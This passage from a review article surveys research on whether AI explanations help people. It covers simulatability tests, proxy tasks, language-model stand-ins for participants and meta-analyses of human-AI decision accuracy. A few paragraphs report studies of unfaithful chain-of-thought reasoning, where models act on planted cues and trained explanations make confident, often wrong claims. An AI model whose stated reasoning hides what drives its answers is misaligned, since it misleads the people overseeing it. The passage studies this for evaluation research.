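The same problem appears in reading comprehension. In a second paper from 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth had a judge predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage. The models' chains of thought raised the judge's exact matches by 18 to 24 points, but explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4. Naming the sentence that most influenced the first answer added 10 to 17 points, while naming single words added almost nothing. One model's chain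 of thought raised exact matches by 24 points when the judge predicted that model and by about 18 when it predicted the others, so much of what the judge learned was evidently about the passage. In one case, the reasoning mentioned that the passage had nothing about an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which helped the judge see that a question about its founding had no answer.

Researchers have also tried to train models so that their reasoning makes their answers easier to predict. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) planted cues in questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. They rewarded reasoning that let a judge predict what the model would answer without the cue. The model could still defer to professors as long as its reasoning showed this. The judge's score rose by 35 points on planted cues,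 but by only 2 on more varied follow-up questions.

Results were worse for unexpected behavior in realistic conversations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find such behavior and test its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers then asked five judges to predict which edits would change a model's behavior. Explanations from the two models tested did not improve any judge's predictions. The cases were probably harder than Mayne and colleagues' records, where an explanation could name the few facts that mattered. After the researchers trained the models on the agent's findings, the models' explanations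 helped the weaker judges but misled the stronger ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

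## Do proxy tests show whether an explanation is useful?

An experiment in which loan officers decide real applications is slow and expensive, so researchers often use proxy tests. They ask people to guess the model's answer, ask which explanation people like or trust, or replace the participants with software. Each of these tests can favor the wrong explanation. They can still help researchers discard weak candidates, but few studies have compared their results with how people perform on a real task, and most of those comparisons were small.

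### The same food, two tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim had left open whether success in an easy test predicts success in a harder one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this with two online experiments. They used the same pictures and almost the same explanations in both, but gave participants a different task in each.

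Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time and put its mistakes at the same six positions for everyone.

The AI's explanations came in two styles. One showed four other plates the AI had identified as similar and left participants to draw their own conclusions. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized. Either style could expose a mistake. Similar plates suggested that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and an ingredient list included avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. Everyone who received explanations saw one style for 12 plates and the other for the remaining 12.

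The first experiment used a proxy task in which 183 participants read the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second experiment, 102 new participants judged the fat content themselves, without being told the true figure. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendation alone, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

| | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: similar plates | Own decision: ingredients |
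|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who preferred this style | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred explanations that showed similar plates, even though they were asked which AI they would want if they had to judge fat content themselves. People who actually had to judge fat content preferred explanations that showed ingredients.

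In the second experiment, people were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the explanation style they preferred. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredients. When the advice was right, they did about equally well with both (78% and 81%). Because the AI was right on three plates out of four, overall accuracy was almost the same for the two styles, at about 74% and 73%.

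People without an AI got 46% right, slightly worse than chance. AI advice alone raised accuracy to 68%, and advice with explanations raised it to 74%. The AI by itself would have scored 75%, so people working with it did no better than the AI alone. The six-point gain from explanations is also less certain than one would expect from the p-value of 0.02, because the advice-only group had just 19 people and the test treated each person's 24 answers as if they came from 24 different people.

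### What the food experiments can support

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 62% and 37% is large for groups of this size, and Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

However, only people's opinions reversed. Neither task found a significant difference in overall accuracy between the styles, and participants in the proxy task scored 64% with both. The proxy task's failure was narrower and arguably more serious, because it gave no sign that one style was better for catching the AI's mistakes. A team that relied on it would have called the two styles equal and then probably chosen the one its participants liked, which in this case happened to be the safer one.

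The experiments covered one topic, one simulated AI and two explanation styles. The styles called for different kinds of reasoning, but one also used pictures while the other used words. The tasks had different goals, but only the people predicting the AI's answers knew the true fat content. The "real" task was still an online quiz, and the answers didn't affect anyone's diet. One counterexample shows that a proxy task can mislead, but not how often this happens. A doctor who uses the same system every day might also behave differently from both groups.

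Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. Predicting the AI's decision requires studying its explanation, and participants found the ingredient lists more demanding. Someone who only has to judge the food can skip the explanation and accept the advice. On this account, people in the second experiment may have trusted the ingredient lists because the lists looked competent, without working through them.

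A third study gave this idea some support, partly by accident. Eleven people did the real task in a lab while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, much as cognitive forcing does by making people think before they accept advice. But most of them were graduate students, while the online participants were Mechanical Turk workers, and that difference could also explain the result.

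### What people say they like and trust

Ratings are the easiest substitute to collect, since a researcher only has to add a few questions to a survey. The food experiments add to earlier evidence, including Hase and Bansal's, that ratings are a poor guide to performance. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which more confident participants tended to perform worse. They also cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when a misleading explanation hid the bias as when a truthful one revealed it.

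Lakkaraju and Bastani's result shows why a high trust score is not a success in itself. Trust should rise and fall with a model's reliability. In the food experiment, explanations raised average trust from 3.17 to 3.56, but participants rated the AI as a whole, so we can't tell from the increase whether they trusted the good recommendations more or the bad ones.

Ratings are still useful because users may ignore or switch off a system they dislike, however well it performs in the lab. Only users can say whether an explanation feels tiring or confusing. Buçinca and colleagues recommend collecting ratings alongside measures of performance.

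### The case for a cheap first test

Nobody can test every explanation method on working doctors, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that insisting on realistic experiments could slow the field down. Their proxy task took about seven minutes and paid participants $2, while the real task took ten minutes and paid $5. The saving was small, but it would be far larger if the real task needed radiologists.

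Proxy tasks also give researchers more control. In a real decision, an explanation can fail because people ignored it, misunderstood it or already knew the answer. A prediction task makes them attend to the model, so they are not failing because they ignored the explanation. If they still learn nothing about the model, a loan officer using the same explanation at work probably won't either.

This makes a proxy task more useful for rejecting explanations than for approving them, though it can also reject useful ones. The similar plates helped people predict the AI's answers no more than the ingredients did, but they helped people catch more of its mistakes. An explanation might likewise help a loan officer notice that the network has misread a payslip without helping her predict its later decisions. Researchers should therefore choose a first test that resembles the decision they care about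 and includes cases where the model is wrong.

### Training a program to take the test

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed SimEvals, an even cheaper first test in which a trained model takes the participant's place. Suppose the bank wants to know whether LIME would help its staff predict the network's decisions. A researcher builds a table in which each row holds an applicant's details, the LIME scores for that applicant, and the network's decision. The researcher trains the model on some of the rows to predict the decision from the other columns, tests it on the remaining rows, and repeats the process with another explanation method and with no explanation. If the model does much better with LIME, the LIME scores contain information about the network's decisions.

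Chen and colleagues compared such programs with people on three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output on income data, and the figures for people came from Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two, they recruited 80 people online, 20 per condition. Participants practiced on 15 cases with feedback, then answered 15 more without it. In one task, they saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and judged whether the model would give a longer piece a higher price. In the other, they judged whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age of 38 had replaced the real ages of some high earners.

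| Task | Information given | Program correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Detect faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
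| | No explanation | 67% | 41% |

(A GAM, or generalized additive model, adds up a separate curve for each input, and the curves serve as the explanation.)

When one explanation helped the program much more than another, it also helped people more. No single method was best for every task. LIME was the best for predicting the effect of a change but the worst of the three for detecting faulty data.

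The match on the first task is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program and the people were tested differently. The program was given a LIME explanation of the case it had to predict, which may have revealed the answer and produced its 100% score. In Hase and Bansal's test of new inputs, people saw no explanation of the case they had to predict. People's 82% score also combines results from that test and one on edited inputs.

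On the other two tasks, people and programs had the same information. But these are only two comparisons, and the furniture task was an artificial problem that the researchers had built expecting LIME to do well. Small differences did not carry over from the program to people. The program did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from small differences, and they mention that an earlier simulated test by Danish Pruthi and others gave considerably different results from the same team's study with people.

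A program's score measures whether the explanation contains the answer, not whether a person can find it. With SHAP, the program detected every case of faulty data, while people got 67% right. In pilot studies for the furniture task, people struggled once there were three or more measurements, and some treated a definition in the instructions as a strategy for answering.

The choice of program matters too. After 16 training examples with LIME, the neural network that Chen and colleagues used for the furniture task was right 94.5% of the time, while a program based on decision trees was right only 48%. With 64 examples, the decision-tree program reached 99.6%. A researcher who used only the decision-tree program and stopped at 16 examples would have discarded LIME, the only explanation that helped people.

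### Language models as participants

A researcher can describe an experiment to a language model instead of training it for each new task. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models this way to test concept-based explanations, which look for patterns in a network's internal activity and describe each one in words. For example, in a network that predicts a person's profession from a short biography, one pattern might respond to "teeth" and "dentistry" and count toward the answer "dentist".

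In ConSim, a language model acts as the simulator, meaning that it tries to predict what the network will say. The test has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each profession.
2. It studies 20 texts with the network's answers, sometimes with the concepts behind each answer.
3. It predicts the network's answers for 20 new texts, with no explanations.

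The main simulator, GPT-4o-mini, went through 24,560 combinations of dataset, network, explanation method and other settings for about $7, enough to pay three or four people in the proxy food experiment. Poché and colleagues ranked five ways of extracting concepts by how often each beat the others under the same settings. Three ranked above having no explanation and two ranked below. Two versions of Google's Gemini gave similar rankings on a smaller set of tests.

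Explanations made no clear difference when the simulator could see the real names of the professions. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was inferring the profession directly instead of using the concepts, so they also ran versions with code names, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". Explanations clearly helped in those versions. The researchers admitted that there was "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods the same way.

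### Solving the task without the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found faults in both versions of the test. They rebuilt ConSim with newer simulators, more datasets and two more kinds of explanation, broadly reproduced the original ranking, and then asked what the scores meant.

The first fault affects the version with real names. Half of the test texts were ones the network had misclassified, as in Hase and Bansal's tests. With 20 texts, a simulator that always gives the true answer should match the network on only 10. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when given the task description and class names without examples or explanations. To match 14 of the 20 answers, a simulator has to repeat at least four of the network's ten mistakes. Apparently the same texts were difficult for both the simulators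 and the networks.

Adding explanations changed few predictions. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave only a concept that counted against "dentist", with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". The simulator scored 71.2% with both. The clearest gains came on texts with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator was less able to rely on its own judgment. Telling it explicitly to imitate another classifier generally lowered its score.

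Poché and colleagues caution that this does not prove the simulators did not use the explanations. An explanation that contains little new information would also change few predictions. But the same pattern appeared with concepts, feature attributions and written justifications, and with three of the four simulators. A fault in the test is therefore more likely than a separate failure of every method.

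### An explanation that only leaks the label

Code names were meant to prevent this shortcut, but they created another one. If researchers rename dentist, physician and surgeon Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2, a simulator that reads about somebody who fills cavities can still tell she is a dentist. But with no examples or explanations, it has to guess the code and will be right about a third of the time.

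Poché and colleagues then added a deliberately empty explanation, in which each concept is just the name of a class. It pairs Class_0 with the concept "dentist", Class_1 with "physician" and Class_2 with "surgeon". The simulator can now sort the biographies using its own knowledge and convert each answer to the matching class code. Its score rises, although the explanation contains no information about which words the network relies on or when the network goes wrong.

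This empty explanation scored highest in every version of the test with code names, above all the real concept methods. A real method can therefore score well just because its concepts reveal what the codes stand for. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fix this, since a concept described as "teeth, dentistry" reveals the code for "dentist" just as well.

The leaked information has some use, since a person using the network would also need to know what its codes meant. But it is the same for every method and requires no analysis of the network. A fairer measure of a concept method is how much it adds to the empty explanation, and none of the methods tested added anything. Poché and colleagues recommend always including the empty explanation as a baseline, along with more cases where the network is wrong and tasks that the simulator cannot easily solve by itself.

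The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might use explanations better, but it would also have more knowledge of the tasks, so it is unclear whether the first fault would shrink or grow.

### Do language models rank explanations as people do?

Even a test without these faults would need a comparison with people. ConSim relied on a comparison by Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024). *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* gave seven language models the questions from an experiment on two kinds of explanation, in which people judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit and whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe. The best models reproduced six of the experiment's nine statistical results. They did well at predictions and worst at reporting confidence. If each match were a coin toss, six or more of the nine would match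 about a quarter of the time, so one experiment of this kind is weak evidence that models can stand in for people. Hong and Roth's later finding is evidence against it, since explanations helped their model judges far more than their volunteers.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, made a broader comparison in November 2026, with 14 language models and adapted versions of five earlier studies with people. They argue that a language model does not have to match people's scores as long as it puts the explanations in the same order. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ be the language model's errors in reproducing them. The order is certain to survive if

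$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 59% with another. A language model that scores ten points higher than people with both explanations still ranks them correctly. If it scores four points higher with the first and 12 points higher with the second, it gets 68% and 71%, and ranks them in the wrong order. The method is therefore most reliable when explanations differ a lot in their effect on people, but in most experiments with people the differences have been small.

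The average rank correlation between the language models and people was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three things has a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. A study of film recommendations with six conditions is more convincing, with an average of 0.76. But it measured how much people said they wanted to see a film, so it shows that language models can imitate ratings, not that they can identify which explanation improves decisions.

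Kenny and colleagues also had a problem similar to the first fault in ConSim. The language models classified biographies so accurately without help that explanations could do little to improve their accuracy. The researchers left that task out of the main average and advised particular caution with text classification. They recommend using language models to shortlist explanations, which could then be tested on people, but not to replace user studies.

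## Do explanations improve decisions made with AI advice?

People who receive AI advice usually make better decisions than people who don't. Explaining the advice has made little further difference on average. Most pairs of a person and an AI have done worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations often lead people to accept more of the advice, whether it is right or wrong.

### Better than the person, worse than the AI

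In a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, crowd workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Working alone, they were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as chance. With an AI's help, they were right 74.6% of the time, but the AI alone was more accurate, at 87.0%.

Complementary performance, where person and AI together beat either alone, is a higher standard. For a decision with two possible answers, their joint accuracy is

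$$\text{joint accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

Here $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $r$ is the share of its correct recommendations that the person accepts, and $w$ is the share of its wrong recommendations that the person rejects. Someone who accepts every recommendation scores $a$. In 100 hotel reviews, this AI would be right about 87 times and wrong about 13. A person who caught all 13 mistakes but also rejected 13 correct recommendations would do no better than the AI.

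It is sometimes enough for a person with AI advice to do better than the person alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this "human augmentation" and consider it a suitable measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a bank must have a loan officer make the final decision, it needs to know whether the AI helps her. A person may also be worth keeping if she prevents a few very expensive mistakes, even if her involvement lowers average accuracy somewhat.

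### Earlier studies reread

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal (not Mohit Bansal, who worked with Hase), Wu and colleagues (2021) added the AI's own score to results from earlier experiments. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows where the joint score falls between the person's score (0%) and the AI's (100%). Complementary performance would require more than 100%.

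| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Fake hotel reviews (a later study by Lai and others) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Income category (Zhang and others) | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Fat content of food (Buçinca and others) | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| Risk of low blood oxygen (score from 0 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
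| Loan defaults (rescaled score) | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 68% |
| Apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

The AI working alone did best in every row. The apartment model's error is higher in the table than the $165,000 implied by the published list of apartments, but by either figure the model beat the people who used it. Bansal and colleagues found one possible exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations, but that study did not compare explanations with something simpler, such as showing the book's title.

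The table also doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because it compares people who had both advice and explanations with people who had neither. Bansal and colleagues wrote that explanations had improved accuracy in these studies, but that is doubtful for the 2020 income study by Zhang and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some saw only the AI's prediction, some also saw its confidence, and some saw SHAP scores for the inputs. According to Ma's *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), Zhang and colleagues also varied whether participants knew if the model had considered marital status.

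Neither confidence scores nor SHAP improved accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists average scores of 70.0% with the prediction alone, 69.8% with confidence and 65.5% with SHAP. The last two groups had only nine people each, so the drop is weak evidence that SHAP reduced accuracy. Confidence scores did help people trust the AI more when it was more confident. However, people and the AI tended to be unsure about the same cases, so a person who knew that the AI might be wrong often had no better answer.

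### An AI no better than the people

When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, they have few chances to improve on it. Bansal and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks, with about 100 people in each condition. One task used 50 beer reviews and another used 50 book reviews, and workers judged whether each review was positive. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

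In pilot studies, people working without AI scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the law questions. The researchers selected examples on which the AI scored 84%, 84% and 65%. They also paid a bonus for scores above 90% on the reviews, which nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

Everyone who had an AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw one of these explanations:

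- **Top answer:** highlighted words that supported the AI's recommendation.
- **Top two answers:** words for the recommendation in one color and words for the alternative in another.
- **Adaptive:** only the top answer when the AI was confident, but both answers when it was less sure.

LIME chose the highlighted words. Because pilot participants had complained about poor explanations, the researchers added a version of the adaptive condition in which one researcher picked the phrases by hand. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the law questions, so these had short written arguments instead. The arguments for correct answers were based on the preparation book, and a researcher wrote the ones for wrong answers.

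The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Except for the AI's own scores, the figures are the ones Schemmer and colleagues used. Many are approximate because Bansal and colleagues presented these results mainly in a chart.

| Condition | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 82 | 87.5 | 58 |
| AI alone | 84 | 84 | 65 |
| Advice and confidence | 89 | 90.5 | 69.5 |
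| Top answer explained | 88 | 92 | 68.5 |
| Top two answers explained | 87.5 | 91 | 68 |
| Adaptive, chosen by LIME | 88 | 92 | |
| Adaptive, written by a researcher | 89.5 | 91 | 70 |

People with AI advice outperformed both the AI and the unaided group in every condition, so complementary performance is possible. They did this even when they saw only the AI's confidence score. Adding an explanation changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +1.5 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Even the researcher's explanations were no better than LIME's.

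The groups were large enough to make a big benefit unlikely. Based on the spread of individual scores that Schemmer and colleagues recorded, a rough 95% interval for the effect of explaining the top answer is −2.5 to +0.5 points for beer reviews, −0.3 to +3.3 for book reviews and −4.5 to +2.5 for law questions. A useful gain of two or three points is still possible on the book reviews or law questions.

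Bansal and colleagues chose confidence scores as a baseline because most models can produce them and they often indicate when a model is likely to be wrong, which makes the baseline demanding. Explanations added little to a recommendation that already had a confidence score, but the result leaves open whether they would improve on a recommendation without a score.

### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

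The overall differences were small, but on beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The explanations made them more likely to agree with the AI in both cases.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a change. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set and wrong on eight. If an explanation made people one point more accurate on the 42 and five points less accurate on the eight, their overall accuracy would rise by only 0.04 points (0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5). A bank that tracked only its loan officers' overall accuracy would not see that they had become noticeably worse at catching the network's mistakes.

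On book reviews, by contrast, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer did 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were ones that unaided people seldom made. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less. In written comments, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law questions.

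The adaptive explanations were meant to make people more careful when the AI was unsure, and people did agree with it less often in those cases. The AI made seven of its eight mistakes in the half of each set of reviews where it was less confident, but it was right about the other 18 reviews in that half. Because people were suspicious of its advice in general, they rejected good advice as well as bad, and the adaptive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

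Participants still liked some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence, although the two groups were almost equally accurate. Some people also said that the highlights helped them read faster. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but saving time without losing accuracy would be a benefit.

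### Pooling the experiments

A more direct test of explanations compares people who see a recommendation with people who see the same recommendation explained. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) ran this test on two real datasets in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*. AI predictions tended to help people, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations helped further. On the income data, according to Schemmer and colleagues' figures, people scored 64% alone, 70% with a prediction and 73% with a prediction and an Anchor rule explaining it. When they had to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, they scored 63.7%, 63.9% and 60.0% under the same three conditions.

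Meta-analyses combine results from experiments that use different tasks and scales, so researchers usually convert each result into a standardized difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardized difference of 0.5 is a gap of five points.

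Schemmer and colleagues' 2022 analysis included only experiments that used a classification task, reported average accuracy, and assigned each participant to one condition. Nine of 393 articles qualified. People who had AI advice with explanations did clearly better than people with no AI, by 0.59. But compared with people who had the advice alone, the difference was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

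That second figure rests on 11 comparisons and 999 participants, and all the experiments took place online. Schemmer and colleagues also counted a confidence score as an explanation. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, everyone who received advice also saw the AI's confidence, so it supplied 14 of the 33 comparisons with unaided people but none of the 11 with advice alone.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the analysis with 27 articles and 7,706 participants for the main comparison. Haag used similar restrictions and also excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's output or saw explanations only after the task. Explanations had an advantage of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) over advice alone, which is about one percentage point if the spread is 10 points.

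Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, for example from poorly documented random assignment. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk experiments and 0.05 in low-risk ones, where it was not significant. Leaving out the high-risk experiments reduced the overall estimate only from 0.09 to 0.07, although the interval then just included zero. The effects of feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly.

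Haag treated a confidence score as part of ordinary AI advice, while Schemmer and colleagues did not. Some of Haag's comparisons therefore compared explanations with the stronger baseline that Bansal and colleagues had recommended. Both analyses point to a small average effect, so this difference probably did not matter much.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues asked the broader question of whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They included only experiments that reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the combination, which left 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than the person alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (an effect size of −0.23).

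The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One study used the same interface for two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at detecting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with it at classifying photographs of birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice.

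Experiments with explanations did not have significantly better results than those without, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations. The evidence for that suggestion is fairly weak because it comes from comparing different experiments, which also differed in their tasks, AI systems and participants. Schemmer and colleagues, like Haag, compared groups within the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of explanations might depend on the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

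In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI such as language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the results. They found 420 suitable papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the few experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

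| Meta-analysis | Papers | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of person and AI | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 | | 0.07, not significant |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 74 | 0.64 | −0.23 | Not significant across experiments |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 | | 0.09, less in better experiments |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 | 0.53 | −0.35 | Larger gains over the person alone |

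This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over the person alone, possibly because language models give more useful explanations than older methods did. But this again compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. They also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process, so errors by the agents could have affected the results.

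### Explanations written by language models

Two experiments from 2026 tested language models' explanations directly. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy.

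Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance rose, most clearly with the neutral explanations. The extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either kind of persuasive explanation, but the difference could be due to chance.

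The other experiment had a more positive result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, based on photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's explanations, which raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, equivalent to a gain in accuracy of about three percentage points. The result was significant in the planned one-sided test, but the usual two-sided interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.33.

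People with explanations accepted 74.6% of the AI's correct recommendations, up from 69.9%. They rejected 37.7% of its wrong ones, slightly fewer than the 40.0% without explanations. Putting these figures into the formula for joint accuracy gives

$$0.75 \times 69.9 + 0.25 \times 40.0 = 62.4\%$$

without explanations and

$$0.75 \times 74.6 + 0.25 \times 37.7 = 65.4\%$$

with them. The gain came from agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right, and there was no sign that people had become better at spotting its mistakes. They would have scored 75% by accepting everything.

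Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. The separate verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, the net effect was a gain of about two points, which was not significant. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, the net effect would have been a loss of about half a point.

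The two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. Mishra and colleagues estimated that comparing two groups of 120 people would reliably detect a difference of at least 3.7 points. Marusich and colleagues had only 80 people for each style of explanation, so they could easily have missed a gain of three points. In both experiments, people followed the AI's advice more often when it came with an explanation, but there was no evidence that they got better at telling good advice from bad.

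### From crowd workers to professionals

Most of this evidence comes from crowd workers who spent perhaps 15 minutes on an unfamiliar task. Such experiments isolate the effect of an explanation well, because researchers can recruit hundreds of people, assign them at random and show everyone the same AI mistakes. They also show fairly well how laypeople use advice about everyday subjects, such as whether a review is positive.

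These experiments are weaker evidence about professionals, who may know enough to see that an explanation makes no sense. Bansal and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to experts in fields such as medical diagnosis. Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and appraisers because they might have found the task too easy. Ma's survey, written in 2022, adds that most experiments had used simple models, so they are also weaker evidence about explanations of complex ones.

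It is hard to predict which way professionals would differ. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people add more when they are better than the AI, which suggests that skilled professionals could gain more from advice than crowd workers do. Their 2026 analysis also found smaller gains among crowd workers than among other participants, although their 2024 analysis found no significant difference. Neither result is specifically about explanations, though, and a busy doctor might have less time to read an explanation than someone paid to take part in an experiment.

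Professionals also learn about an AI's mistakes differently. Bansal and colleagues' participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, so they could notice when the AI was unreliable. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

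## Why do explanations fail to help, and when do they succeed?

Researchers have given four main reasons why explanations so rarely improve decisions. People may not think about the explanations, may find them not worth the effort, may be unable to use them to check the AI's answer, or may know too little about the task to spot a mistake. Each reason has some experimental support, and they overlap. Explanations have helped most clearly where they made checking an answer much easier than working it out.

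### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, blamed people's lack of engagement with explanations. They suspected that people seldom study each explanation and instead act on a general impression of the AI's competence. The presence of an explanation may improve that impression, regardless of its content.

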